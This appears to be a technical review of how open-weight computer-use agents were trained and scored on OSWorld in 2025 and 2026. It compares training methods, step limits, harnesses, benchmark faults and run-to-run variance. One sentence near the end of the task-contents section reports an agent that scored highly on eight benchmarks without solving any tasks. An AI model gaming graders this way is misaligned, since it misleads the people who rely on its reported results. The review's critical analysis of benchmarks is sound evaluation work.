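**ComputerRL.** Lai and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai), started with imitation learning. They assembled about 8,000 tasks with grading functions and had several closed models attempt them. For tasks that no model could solve, they chose a model at random for each action so that the models could make up for one another's weaknesses. They kept only the successful trajectories, about 180,000 steps in total.

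Reinforcement learning followed, with 16 attempts per task, on a system that could run thousands of virtual machines at once. A grading function checked the result of each attempt. In a successful attempt, every correctly formatted action that contributed to the solution earned a reward of 1, and all other actions earned 0.

Progress stalled after 180 training steps. The model's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, had fallen, so its attempts were much alike. Lai and colleagues then ran another round of imitation training on successful attempts from different points in the training, a technique they call Entropulse. This restored some variety, and a second phase of reinforcement learning brought further gains.

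They measured each stage on OSWorld with Qwen2.5-14B, a text-only model, as the backbone:

| Stage | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 15.2% |
| Imitation | 31.9% |
| First phase of reinforcement learning | 42.0% |
| Entropulse | 41.5% |
| Second phase of reinforcement learning | 45.8% |

Imitation added 16.7 points, and the second phase added 13.9. The second phase mattered most for tasks that span several applications, where the success rate rose from 18.9% to 27.2%.

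Besides clicking and typing, these agents could call 103 functions that a language model had written to control applications directly, including 27 for the spreadsheet program. With GPT-4o as the agent, the functions and their harness raised the success rate from 11.2% to 26.2% without any training. They probably explain why an untrained 14-billion-parameter model scored 15.2%, three times the score of Qwen2.5-VL-72B working from screenshots.

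The team's main agent, AutoGLM-OS-9B, is built on Zhipu's GLM models. Its screenshot-based version scored 48.0% on OSWorld-Verified with 50 steps in September 2025. This version had the same functions available, so its score and OpenCUA-72B's 45.0% do not measure quite the same ability.

Li and colleagues trained DART-GUI-7B, an agent that uses only the graphical interface, starting from UI-TARS-1.5-7B. The base model scored 27.5% on OSWorld-Verified with 100 steps in their comparison, while DART-GUI-7B reached 42.1% with 30. XLANG Lab's official run of DART-GUI-7B gave 40.5%, also with 30 steps.

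Li and colleagues put much of their work into reducing waiting time. In a simple system, each virtual machine that finishes an attempt stands idle until the slowest attempt ends and the model has been updated. They let each machine start a new attempt as soon as it finished the last one, and updated the copies of the model one at a time. The share of time that the machines were in use rose from 12.2% to 67.7%.

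They also changed which attempts the model learned from. The model made fewer than the usual eight attempts at tasks it already completed more than 60% of the time. If every attempt at a task failed, the system added a stored success so that the model had at least one to learn from. On 22 tasks that the model had never completed, this raised the success rate from zero to 46%. Training also needed a correction because the copies of the model that made the attempts used lower numerical precision than the copy being trained. Without the correction, the success rate fell from 55% to almost zero.

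The main reservation about DART is that Li and colleagues trained it on 203 of OSWorld's 369 tasks, using the benchmark's own grading scripts as the reward. With the full method, the agent completed 72% of a sample of 45 training tasks, compared with 42.1% of tasks overall. Those 45 tasks may have been easier than average, and the main results do not separate the tasks used in training from the rest. Given *ARPO*'s finding about unfamiliar tasks, the 14.6-point gain probably overstates how much the agent would improve on new tasks. OpenCUA's developers, by contrast, checked that their training data did not overlap with OSWorld.

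ByteDance Seed trained **UI-TARS-2** in a repeating cycle that combined imitation and reinforcement learning. In each round, the current model generated new trajectories. The good ones joined the data for imitation, and the poor ones went into an earlier, broader stage of training. Annotators also supervised the model as it worked. At each step, it proposed actions with its reasoning, and an annotator accepted one or supplied a better one. The resulting data include the screens that the model's own actions led to, which ordinary recordings lack.

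ByteDance Seed used proximal policy optimization (PPO) for reinforcement learning. PPO has the same clipped update as GRPO, but its advantage depends on how the result compares with a value model's estimate instead of with a group of other attempts. The value model is a second model that estimates how much reward to expect from each point in a task. In ByteDance Seed's tests, PPO produced higher and steadier rewards than GRPO.

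Some rewards came from models rather than scripts. For questions that required browsing, a language model compared the agent's answer with a reference. For general tasks on websites, UI-TARS-2 itself judged whether an attempt had succeeded, using the text history and the last five screenshots. On 300 attempts labelled by people, its judgements had an F1 score of 83.8, a measure that accounts for both missed successes and failures marked as successes. It passed a fair number of failed attempts, but training still worked. ByteDance Seed suggests that failed attempts often contain many correct steps, so rewarding them does limited harm.

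Reinforcement learning raised UI-TARS-2's score on OSWorld from 43.0% to 47.5%. Most of the training tasks took place in a web browser, so the gain is some evidence that the skill carries over to desktop programs, though it is only about 1.2 standard errors. Its official OSWorld-Verified score, from October 2025, was 53.1% with 100 steps. ByteDance Seed does not give a step limit for the 47.5%, so the two scores may have been measured under different conditions.

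| Agent | After imitation | After reinforcement learning | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B with ComputerRL | 31.9% | 45.8% | 13.9 |
| DART-GUI-7B | 27.5% | 42.1% | 14.6 |
| UI-TARS-2 | 43.0% | 47.5% | 4.5 |

*Each team's own measurements in 2025. DART used OSWorld-Verified, with 100 steps before and 30 after. The other two teams report these results simply as OSWorld, without a step limit. DART's starting point is the published UI-TARS-1.5-7B.*

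The three gains are hard to compare because one agent could call application functions, another trained on test tasks and the third started from a much stronger model. Still, all three improved on a model that had already learned from demonstrations. *CUA-Lite* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later found that both methods improve open-weight models when training and testing share one harness, which removes one possible source of error. The amount of computation required remains a problem. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) points out that longer tasks require more computation per attempt and make it harder to work out which actions contributed to the outcome.

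### Which scores belong to published weights

Developers who want a verified score on the official leaderboard must disclose their agent's code, but Xie and colleagues let them keep the model private. The leading scores of 2025 therefore need to be sorted by whether the model can be downloaded.

| Agent | OSWorld-Verified | Steps | Date of entry | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-2 | 53.1% | 100 | October 2025 | no release announced in the report |
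| AutoGLM-OS-9B | 48.0% | 50 | September 2025 | paper announces code and a benchmark |
| OpenCUA-72B | 45.0% | 100 | October 2025 | published |
| DART-GUI-7B | 40.5% | 30 | January 2026 | promised in the paper |
| OpenCUA-32B | 34.8% | 100 | July 2025 | published |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 32.1% | 15 | September 2025 | published |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 27.4% | 100 | July 2025 | published |

UI-TARS-2 has the highest score in the table, but it is not an open-weight result. ByteDance Seed built the agent on its own 230-billion-parameter model, Seed-thinking-1.6, and the report includes code and a demonstration but no weights. AutoGLM-OS-9B was trained from open models, but that alone does not make the trained agent open. DART-GUI-7B's entry dates from January 2026, although the checkpoint's name suggests September 2025.

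This leaves OpenCUA-72B as the strongest of these agents with clearly published weights. Its project page dates the release to 3 October 2025. The leaderboard lists the tested version as a preview, but the model card reports the same 45.0% score for the published model. That is slightly above the 41.4% that Anthropic's closed Claude Sonnet 4 scored with 100 steps in July. By the end of October, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had reached 62.9% with the same step limit.

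GUI-Owl-7B, from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, did well for its size and step limit. With 15 steps, UI-TARS-1.5-7B scored 24.5% and OpenCUA-7B scored 24.3%. In September, the larger GUI-Owl-32B scored 38.9% with 50 steps as part of a composite agent called Mobile-Agent-v3.

Qwen3-VL, Alibaba's next general model family, gave later agents a stronger starting point. Wang and colleagues list it among the open models with 38.1% on OSWorld-Verified at 100 steps, without naming the size. Qwen2.5-VL-72B had scored 5.0%. A developer who built on Qwen3-VL would therefore begin with much of the ability that OpenCUA's team had to add, and a high final score would be weaker evidence of what the developer's own training contributed. In October, the leaderboard recorded 41.6% for Qwen3-VL-Flash, also with 100 steps. Alibaba offers the Flash models through its cloud service, so that score does not belong to a downloadable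 checkpoint.

The last notable entry of the year was EvoCUA, an agent from the Chinese delivery company Meituan. It scored 50.3% on OSWorld-Verified on 24 December 2025 with a 50-step limit, according to Yutori's copy of the leaderboard. OpenCUA-72B had scored 44.9% under the same limit, a difference of about 1.5 standard errors. Meituan submitted later checkpoints of EvoCUA in January 2026.

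## Why one model has several OSWorld scores

The OSWorld scores from 2024 and late 2025 come from two different versions of the benchmark. XLANG Lab released the first in April 2024 after more than 400 hours of checking. Moonshot AI, OpenAI, Anthropic, ByteDance and others later reported about 300 faults in it. About ten people spent roughly two months on repairs, and the lab released the repaired version as OSWorld-Verified in July 2025.

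Many of the faults came from the live web. Google search and several shopping sites blocked agents as robots or showed them CAPTCHAs. One task required a file export that speedtest.net no longer offered, and booking tasks stopped working as their dates passed. Some instructions were ambiguous. "Fill all blank cells", for example, could mean every empty cell or only those in a certain range.

Some grading scripts also rejected correct work. One task asked for double line spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, and an agent could fail it because of the spacing of the empty line between them. Other scripts rejected spreadsheet formulas that did the same thing as the reference formula but were written differently. OSWorld had classed changing the background in VS Code as impossible, but agents found an extension that could do it.

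XLANG Lab mainly fixed the grading scripts. They now accept more than one reference answer where a task has several correct ones, and they ignore harmless differences such as a dollar sign in a currency column. The lab also replaced some blocked websites with similar ones and made the set-up wait until a program had opened. It moved testing to Amazon's cloud, where up to 50 virtual machines run at once. Before that move, scores could depend on the speed of the tester's computer.

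Scores from before and after the rebuild are not directly comparable, and no fixed correction converts old scores into new ones. Epoch AI found that the July update changed most instructions as well as the scripts, and that a further 10% or so changed afterwards, although XLANG Lab wanted to preserve continuity and says it changed instructions only where it had to. Repairs should raise scores on average, because agents can now pass tasks that used to be broken, but the few available comparisons are mixed. OpenAI's computer-use model scored 32.6% with a 50-step limit on the original version, according to Steel.dev's *OSWorld* leaderboard (2026), a tracker of published scores. It scored 31.3% with the same limit on OSWorld-Verified. The framework Agent S2 with Google's Gemini 2.5 rose from 41.4% to 45.8%, though the step limits may have differed.

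The name doesn't always identify the version either. XLANG Lab replaced the tasks at the same web address, and many developers still write "OSWorld" when they mean the repaired version. The date of the run is often the best clue to which version they used.

### Step limits

The official results table, which Yutori reproduces, lists several agents at more than one step limit.

| Agent | Date | Code actions | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
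|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | October 2025 | no | 42.9% | 58.1% | 62.9% |
| OpenCUA-72B | October 2025 | no | 39.0% | 44.9% | 45.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | July 2025 | no | 31.2% | 43.9% | 41.4% |
| o3 | July 2025 | no | 9.1% | 17.2% | 23.0% |
| AutoGLM-OS-9B | September 2025 | yes | 46.9% | 48.0% | – |

*OSWorld-Verified. OpenCUA-72B's 100-step score is the average of three runs, and the others are single runs.*

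The closed Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads the open-weight OpenCUA-72B by 3.9 points at 15 steps, which is about one standard error of the difference, and by 17.9 points at 100 steps. Comparing OpenCUA-72B at 100 steps with Claude at 15 would put the open model ahead.

Raising the step limit helps only in attempts that were still running at the old limit. Claude gained 15.2 points between 15 and 50 steps, so it must often have been making progress when the 15-step limit stopped it. Some of those tasks are long, but few OSWorld tasks need more than 20 elementary actions, so part of the gain probably came from shorter tasks on which Claude took detours or corrected mistakes. Agents commonly take such detours. When *OSWorld-Human* (2025) discounted each success for unnecessary steps, the score of Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5 fell from 41.4% to 15.6%, which suggests that the agent took two to three times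 as many steps as it needed.

OpenCUA-72B gained 5.9 points between 15 and 50 steps and almost nothing after that. Wang and colleagues, who trained it, say agents gain little beyond 50 steps because few tasks require that many actions and because the models are poor at detecting their own mistakes, so they spend the extra steps in repetitive loops. The shortage of long tasks applies equally to Claude, which still gained 4.8 points between 50 and 100 steps. That gain is only about 1.3 standard errors, but combined with Claude's much larger gain up to 50 steps, it suggests that Claude recovers from mistakes more often.

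Claude Sonnet 4 scored 2.5 points lower with a limit of 100 steps than with a limit of 50. If an agent behaves the same way under both limits, the higher limit can lower its score only when it completes a task, keeps going and undoes its own work. This is probably rare, so most of the drop is likely to be variation between runs.

AutoGLM-OS-9B gained only 1.1 points from the higher step limit, probably because one call to its application functions can replace a long series of clicks, which lets it do more in fifteen steps than OpenCUA can.

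### Harnesses and code

Changing the harness can change a score by as much as a new model does. *Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four closed models on the first-generation OSWorld through two interfaces, the existing CUA Driver and the paper's own HCU. Each model had the same code tools and surrounding program with both interfaces. HCU sends the model a shortened accessibility tree, lets it request several actions at once, and reports what changed after each batch.

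| Model | CUA Driver | HCU | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 62.3% | 65.6% | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68.7% | 71.6% | 2.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 54.7% | 67.6% | 12.9 |
| Grok 4.7 | 67.9% | 74.7% | 6.8 |

*The first-generation OSWorld, which the paper calls OSWorld 1.0, with 100 steps. Published in October 2026.*

The ranking of models depends on the interface. Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 7.6 points below GPT-5.4 when both use CUA Driver, but 2.0 points above it when both use HCU. The order of Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 also reverses.

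After these experiments, the team refined the interface and its instructions, and GPT-5.4 reached 70.1%. OpenAI reports 75.0% for the same model on OSWorld-Verified, according to Steel.dev. GPT-5.4 therefore has at least four scores, spanning almost 13 points.

Small faults in a harness can look like differences between models. LLM Stats, a site that tracks model results, lists 78.0% on OSWorld-Verified for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 83.4% for its successor, Opus 4.8. Between the two results, Anthropic fixed a bug in the zoom tool and raised the output limit per turn from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens. Opus 4.7 scored 82.8% with both changes, which reduces the gap from 5.4 points to 0.6, according to figures the software company Vellum reports from Anthropic's system card.

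Outside developers get an even wider range of scores from one model. The official table lists four frameworks that used Claude Opus 4.5 as their only model, with 100 steps, and scored 66.0%, 67.1%, 74.5% and 76.3% between December 2025 and April 2026. All but the 67.1% system could also run code.

The table marks which agents had code actions, which had the accessibility tree, and which made several attempts. Yutori also publishes a separate list of single models that had neither the tree nor code, which is a fairer comparison for models that work from the screen. A model with other tools may hardly need the screen. GPT-5.4 scored 65.6% with all of HCU's tools, and 66.1% when Wang, Zhang and colleagues removed the screenshots and the mouse and keyboard controls, leaving it with code and the accessibility tree.

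Running code also reduces the number of steps an agent takes. *OpenGCUA* (2026) compared two harnesses on OSWorld 2.0, a separate benchmark with much longer tasks. One was a conventional harness limited to the graphical interface, and the other was a fuller one that could execute code. With the fuller harness, the average partial-credit score across eight models rose from 45.3% to 64.9%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went from 102.1 steps per task to 33.5, though it produced about as much text. A limit of 100 steps would have stopped many of its attempts in the first harness and probably few in the second.

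### Repeated attempts

Some entries on the official table come from agents that try each task several times. The framework Agent S3 with GPT-5 scored 62.6% on OSWorld-Verified when it made one attempt per task, and 69.9% when it made ten and submitted the one it judged best. Both results are from October 2025, with a limit of 100 steps per attempt. Making ten attempts takes about ten times as much work and requires a way to return the computer to its starting state between attempts. A virtual machine provides this, but an ordinary office computer usually does not, and some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone.

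Pass@k is a different measure. It counts a task as solved if any of k attempts passes the grading script, so it shows what an agent could achieve if it always picked the right attempt. If task i has a probability pᵢ of success on each independent attempt, then over n tasks

pass@k = (1/n) Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ].

OpenCUA-32B scores 34.2% with one attempt per task and 45.6% with three, while OpenCUA-72B rises from 45.0% to 53.2%. If every task had the same 45% chance of success, three attempts would give OpenCUA-72B about 83%. The much smaller gain means the model gets the same result on most tasks nearly every time it tries them.

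A simple model shows how this limits the variation between runs. Suppose that OpenCUA-72B always passes a share a of the tasks, has an even chance on a share b, and always fails the rest. Then a + b/2 = 0.450 and a + 7b/8 = 0.532, so b ≈ 0.22 and a ≈ 0.34. Only the even-chance tasks vary between runs, so the standard deviation should be √(0.22 × 0.25/361), or about 1.2 points. The official table gives 0.9 points over three runs.

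Other agents vary more. Holo3-35B-A3B, from the French company H Company, scored 80.4% on OSWorld-Verified with 100 steps in April 2026, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points over two runs. If that deviation was calculated by dividing by the number of runs, which is consistent with the table's figure for OpenCUA-72B, the two runs were 4.4 points apart, at about 78.2% and 82.6%. The lower score would have put Holo3 below Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1, which scored 80.7% in a single run in July, and the higher score would have put it above. Most entries in the table have only one run, so their listed standard deviation of 0.0 doesn't show how much their scores vary.

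Telling two close agents apart takes many runs. Suppose both agents attempt the same tasks, their scores vary between runs with a standard deviation σ, and the true gap between them is δ. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, each agent needs about

2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ²/δ²

runs. Agent S3 with GPT-5 had a standard deviation of 1.5 points over ten runs. With that value, a 2-point gap requires about 9 runs per agent and a 1-point gap about 35. The requirements are similar in coding. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a power analysis for a benchmark of 500 programming tasks, which gave about 9 runs for a 2-point gain and 36 for a 1-point gain.

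Single runs may be even less reliable on longer tasks. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 three times on one personnel workflow and got very different results. A small difference early in a run can decide the outcome, because an agent can spend 50 steps on an unfamiliar control and then have too few left for the rest of the task.

### The Qwen3.5-9B question

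Users can try to reproduce an open-weight model's published score, but they may fail because their settings differ from the developer's. On Qwen's Hugging Face page for Qwen3.5-9B, one user reported a large gap between the published OSWorld-Verified score and their own result, without giving either number. They had used the official test program with screenshots only, a three-second pause after each action and a limit of 15 steps. They had adapted their harness from code written for an older model, Qwen3-VL. They asked whether Qwen had used the same settings and requested its configuration files. No reply from Qwen appears under the question.

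The step limit is the first possible cause to check. The user set a limit of 15 steps, following the base settings in OSWorld's instructions, but almost all the leading entries on the official table have a limit of 100, including those for Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-Flash and Qwen 3.7 Plus. If Qwen also tested the 9-billion-parameter model with 100 steps, the user's lower limit alone could explain a large gap. Raising the limit from 15 to 100 added 20.0 points to Claude Sonnet 4.5's score and 6.0 to OpenCUA-72B's, but only 0.6 to Qwen2.5-VL-72B's.

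The adapted harness is another possible cause. A newer model may write its actions or coordinates in a different format, or expect a different number of past screenshots. The user could check recordings of the failed attempts to tell which explanation fits. If most attempts ended at step 15 while the agent was still making progress, the step limit is probably the cause. If the agent often declared the task finished too early, clicked in the wrong places or produced actions the program could not read, a higher limit would help little.

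Sometimes two scores differ because they come from different tests. gentic.news lists Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-235B as the strongest open model on OSWorld-Verified, with 66.7%, but that figure is its score on OSWorld-G, a grounding test. According to Steel.dev, Alibaba's report gives the model's Instruct version 31.6% on complete OSWorld tasks.

### What the tasks contain

Even with identical settings, scores can differ by a few points for reasons other than skill at operating a computer. For Epoch AI's 2025 review, one author classified every OSWorld task and another checked a random sample, so its figures for the share of tasks in each category are informed judgements.

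| Property | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| A terminal alone is enough | about 15% |
| Terminal commands and scripts can replace much of the clicking | a further 30% |
| Serious errors make the task invalid | about 10% |
| The task depends on live data from the internet | about 10% |

The errors remained after the July rebuild and can raise or lower a score. In one task, the reference answer to a calculation was 24.93, while the reviewers got 25.27. Another task was to find rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of the month, but the script also required noon pick-up and return times, which weren't in the instruction. A third was to zoom out "a little bit" from 260%, but the script would have accepted 10%. A 10% error rate affects about 36 tasks, enough to matter when the leading agents are a few points apart, though it doesn't cap scores at 90% because some checks are too lax.

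Live data can change a score without anyone editing the benchmark. One hotel search task depended on TripAdvisor's exact page structure, so a redesign would make the task impossible. The same model could then score lower in December than in June.

Ambiguous tasks are harder to count because reviewers can disagree about which ones qualify. One instruction asked the agent to align text boxes on three slides, which could mean moving the boxes or aligning the text inside them. One reviewer considered this fatally ambiguous, while the other thought there was a reasonable best guess, which matched the reference answer. An agent that guesses differently fails even if it operates the program perfectly.

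Epoch AI considers the 10% error rate normal for AI benchmarks but the repeated changes to instructions highly unusual. *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, an audit of several agent benchmarks, also found outdated reference solutions in OSWorld. XLANG Lab does not appear to have answered Epoch AI's review directly. In July 2025, it had already acknowledged that changing websites were a problem and said it was building simulated pages. OSWorld 2.0, which the lab released in June 2026, uses 31 self-hosted websites, according to Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0*.

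Buntz (2026) reported in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that a Berkeley team's agent scored highly on eight agent benchmarks, including OSWorld, without solving any tasks.

### Checklist for comparing two scores

- **Test:** Make sure that both scores are success rates on complete tasks, from the same benchmark version and the same set of 361 or 369 tasks. Check the dates too, because tasks and websites change.
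- **Model:** Find the exact checkpoint, and check whether a second model did the planning.
- **Steps:** Compare scores at the same limit, and check how much the agent can do in one step.
- **Tools:** Look for code actions, direct application functions and the accessibility tree.
- **Attempts:** Separate single attempts from pass@k and from systems that choose the best of several.
- **Spread:** Look for the number of runs. If each agent has only one, treat a gap of less than about four points as unresolved.
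- **Tester:** Check whether XLANG Lab ran the agent or the developer reported the score.

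## 2026: open-weight agents pass the human rate on OSWorld

In spring 2026, open-weight agents passed OSWorld's human success rate of 72.36%. The French developer H Company released Holo3-35B-A3B on 31 March, and it averaged 80.4% in two official runs in April. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored 73.1% that month. At the start of January, the best open-weight score had been 56.7%.

| Model | Developer | Date | Steps | Success rate |
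|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoCUA-32B | Meituan | 6 January | 50 | 56.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | 31 January | 100 | 63.3% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | Alibaba | 27 March | 50 | 55.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | 20 April | 100 | 73.1% |
| Holo3-35B-A3B | H Company | 20 April | 100 | 80.4% |
| MiniMax M3 | MiniMax | 8 June | 100 | 75.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Alibaba | 14 August | not stated | 84.3% |

*OSWorld-Verified, 2026. The first six rows are official results with their test dates. The last is Alibaba's own figure with the date it released the weights.*

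Kimi K2.6 beat the human rate by 0.7 points, about a third of a standard error. Holo3's lead of 8 points is almost four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. However, Xie and colleagues measured the human rate on the original 2024 tasks, so the comparison is across two versions of the benchmark.

The official table, which Yutori copied up to 7 August, does not list licences. Holo3-35B-A3B and Qwen3.8-27B have the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, and Meituan published the January checkpoint of EvoCUA that was tested. MiniMax M3 belongs in the list only if MiniMax released the checkpoint behind the official score. Removing it would not change when an open model first reached any given score, because Holo3 had already scored higher.

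### EvoCUA: generated tasks with automatic checks

Recorded human sessions are expensive, and they do not provide a way to tell whether a new attempt succeeded, which reinforcement learning requires. *EvoCUA* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used a model to write both the tasks and the programs that grade them.

The researchers first divided the use of common desktop programs into small skills. Financial analysis in a spreadsheet, for example, was divided into writing formulas, sorting data and making charts. The system combines these skills with an imagined user, such as a teacher preparing slides, and a set of files. Some of the files are generated by code that varies the names, prices and dates. Others are real images, audio and slides from the internet, which are messier than the generated files.

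A vision-language model then writes the instruction, a reference answer and a grading script. The system runs the script in a virtual machine and returns any error messages to the model, which revises its work until the script runs and passes a quality check. The finished task has the same format as an OSWorld task.

A script that runs can still grade incorrectly. To find such scripts, the team had an existing agent attempt each task and compared the script's grades with a separate reward model's. People inspected a sample of the tasks where the two differed most. This process produced tens of thousands of usable tasks.

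Generated tasks could also duplicate OSWorld's, since the model writing them may have seen the benchmark's public tasks in training. Xue and colleagues removed instructions that meant the same as an OSWorld instruction, along with some tasks that started from identical settings. They also checked the reference answers and grading scripts for overlap. EvoCUA's score is therefore better evidence of ability on new tasks than the score of DART-GUI-7B, which trained on 203 of OSWorld's own tasks. EvoCUA still practised on the same kinds of programs and the same operating system, Ubuntu.

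Training had three stages. The first used only about 1,000 trajectories, which taught the model the available actions and a fixed pattern of reasoning. The model restates the goal at the start, describes the important parts of each screen, and checks the result before it declares the task finished. It can also press and release a key as separate actions, which lets it hold Shift while selecting several items.

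In the second stage, the model attempted the generated tasks and trained on its successes. It made few attempts at tasks it passed reliably and more at tasks it passed only sometimes. Another model removed unnecessary steps from the successful attempts. For impossible tasks, it kept only the final declaration of failure and the reasoning behind it.

The third stage dealt with failed attempts. GRPO, the method behind ComputerRL and DART, discourages every action in a failed attempt, including the correct ones. Xue and colleagues instead compared each failure with a success on the same or a similar task and looked for the first step at which the two diverged although the computer was in an equivalent state. They built two training pairs from each such step:

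- At the step itself, the model learns to prefer the correct action to the mistaken one.
- On the next screen, it learns to prefer stopping, noticing the unexpected result and planning a repair to carrying on as if nothing had happened.

Both pairs use direct preference optimization (DPO). If w is the preferred response and l the rejected one, training reduces

−log σ(β[log(π_θ(w)/π_ref(w)) − log(π_θ(l)/π_ref(l))]),

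where π_θ is the probability under the model in training, π_ref the probability under a fixed earlier copy, β a constant and σ the function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when w becomes more likely relative to l than it was in the earlier copy. If w doubles in probability and l halves, for example, the expression in square brackets rises from 0 to log 4, or about 1.39.

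This training required many virtual machines. Meituan's platform can start tens of thousands within a minute and keep more than 100,000 running at once. The team also fixed small faults that would have taught the model incorrect behavior, such as a keyboard setting that mixed up "<" and ">" and missing fonts that shifted document layouts.

| Test | Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking | EvoCUA-32B |
|---|---|---|
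| OSWorld-Verified (whole tasks) | 41.0% | 56.7% |
| OSWorld-G (grounding) | 64.0 | 63.9 |
| ScreenSpot-Pro (grounding in professional software) | 57.1 | 49.8 |
| MMMU (university-level questions with images) | 78.1 | 68.1 |

*The backbone before training and the agent after it, from Xue and colleagues, January 2026. The backbone had 100 steps on OSWorld-Verified and EvoCUA had 50.*

The success rate rose by 15.7 points, more than four standard errors, although EvoCUA had half as many steps. Grounding did not improve. In 2024, better coordinates had nearly tripled GPT-4o's success rate. By 2026 the backbone already located most targets, so the gain must have come from choosing better actions and recovering from errors. The same training raised an 8-billion-parameter model from 30.6% to 46.1%, about level with OpenCUA-72B.

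The gain came with a loss of general ability, most visible in the ten-point drop on MMMU. Xue and colleagues attribute the loss to the general data they mixed in, which contained no written reasoning and so did not suit a backbone trained to reason at length. Their results with OpenCUA-72B as the starting model support this explanation, since the data suited that model and its MMMU score fell by only 1.5 points.

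GUI-Owl-1.5, from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, scored a similar 55.4% at 50 steps in March. It is also built on Qwen3-VL. Its developers at X-PLUG say they used reinforcement learning on several platforms together, including desktops, phones and browsers. The 1.3-point difference from EvoCUA is well within the sampling error.

### Holo3: practice in synthetic business software

Holo3 made the largest jump of the year. H Company built *Holo3-35B-A3B* from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, according to its model card. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token.

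H Company's *Holo3* (2026) describes the Synthetic Environment Factory, where coding agents build websites from scratch to fit a described business scenario. These might include an online shop, a customer database or an email inbox. The coding agents also write tasks of varying difficulty and scripts that verify the results. EvoCUA's system generated tasks and files for existing programs, whereas H Company's generates the programs too. The computer-use agent therefore encounters many unfamiliar interfaces, without the risk that a live website will change or block it.

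Besides training the agent on these websites, H Company generated navigation examples from instructions written by people and by models. It varied the examples automatically to prepare the agent for unexpected situations, then used reinforcement learning on a filtered set of examples.

H Company wrote 486 business tasks to test Holo3. In one of the harder ones, the agent has to find equipment prices in a PDF, compare each with an employee's remaining budget, and email every employee an approval or a rejection. The company reports that Holo3 leads its competitors on the single-application tasks. These tasks resemble the training environments and come from the same company, so they are weak evidence of how Holo3 performs on other software. OSWorld provides better evidence because its desktop programs are less like the synthetic websites.

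As with EvoCUA, clicking accuracy does not seem to explain the improvement. H Company says that Holo3 succeeds more often than Qwen3.5 models with equally good grounding. Its announcement does not separate the effects of the different kinds of training, or describe a check like Xue and colleagues' for overlap with OSWorld's tasks.

H Company reported 77.8% for Holo3-35B-A3B when it released the model, slightly below the 80.4% average of two official runs. If the company's figure comes from a single run, the three runs average 79.5%. The larger Holo3-122B-A10B scored 78.85% in the company's tests, but this is not an open-weight result because H Company offered that model through its paid service and announced downloadable weights only for the smaller one.

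### General-purpose models learn to operate a screen

Most of the strongest open entries of 2025, including OpenCUA, UI-TARS and GUI-Owl, were specialized for computer use. In 2026, general-purpose models overtook nearly all the specialized ones. Kimi K2.5 scored 63.3% at the end of January, above EvoCUA but with twice as many steps. Less than three months later, Kimi K2.6 scored 73.1%, and MiniMax M3 reached 75.2% in June. The main exception is Holo3, a specialized model that began as a general-purpose one.

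Alibaba's Qwen models show how this change came about. In 2025, the company developed its vision-language models, such as Qwen3-VL, separately from its text models. It combined the two in Qwen3.5, which it began releasing on 16 February 2026. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* explains that Qwen3.5 was trained on text and images together from the start, whereas the usual method attaches an image encoder to a finished language model. Qwen also reports using reinforcement learning in a very large number of simulated environments, on progressively harder tasks. A team that started from Qwen3.5 therefore had a model that could already read a screen, write code and carry out multi-step tasks.

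Alibaba released two later models in the series, Qwen3.6-27B on 22 April and Qwen3.8-27B on 14 August. Both are dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Each has 27 billion parameters, so we can compare them to measure progress at a constant size.

| Test | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.8-27B | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified (computer use) | 63.9 | 84.3 | 20.4 |
| WebArena-Verified (websites) | 48.8 | 64.8 | 16.0 |
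| DeepSWE 1.1 (programming) | 13.3 | 42.2 | 28.9 |
| BabyVision (visual reasoning) | 28.9 | 65.7 | 36.8 |
| OmniDocBench 1.5 (reading documents) | 89.4 | 91.1 | 1.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 87.8 | 89.2 | 1.4 |

*Alibaba's own measurements, August 2026. The BabyVision scores are those without a code interpreter.*

On OSWorld-Verified, the newer model completes about 74 more tasks and fails less than half as often. The gain is more than six standard errors and took under four months. Because the newer model is no larger, the gain must come from better training or a better test harness.

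In the other rows, the model improved most on tasks with many steps and on difficult visual puzzles. It improved very little on science questions and on reading documents, where scores were already near 90 and had less room to rise. Still, the pattern fits the methods that *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports for Qwen3.8-Max, the largest model in the family, which suggests that this kind of training helped. Alibaba trained it by reinforcement learning on office and programming work that ranged from single requests to projects lasting several days, in folders of varying complexity and with different harnesses. The reward system executed the model's code, compared its text and rendered images with written criteria, and used other agents to inspect the results. The article calls Qwen3.8-27B a distilled descendant of Qwen3.8-Max, meaning that the smaller model learned from the larger one's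 output.

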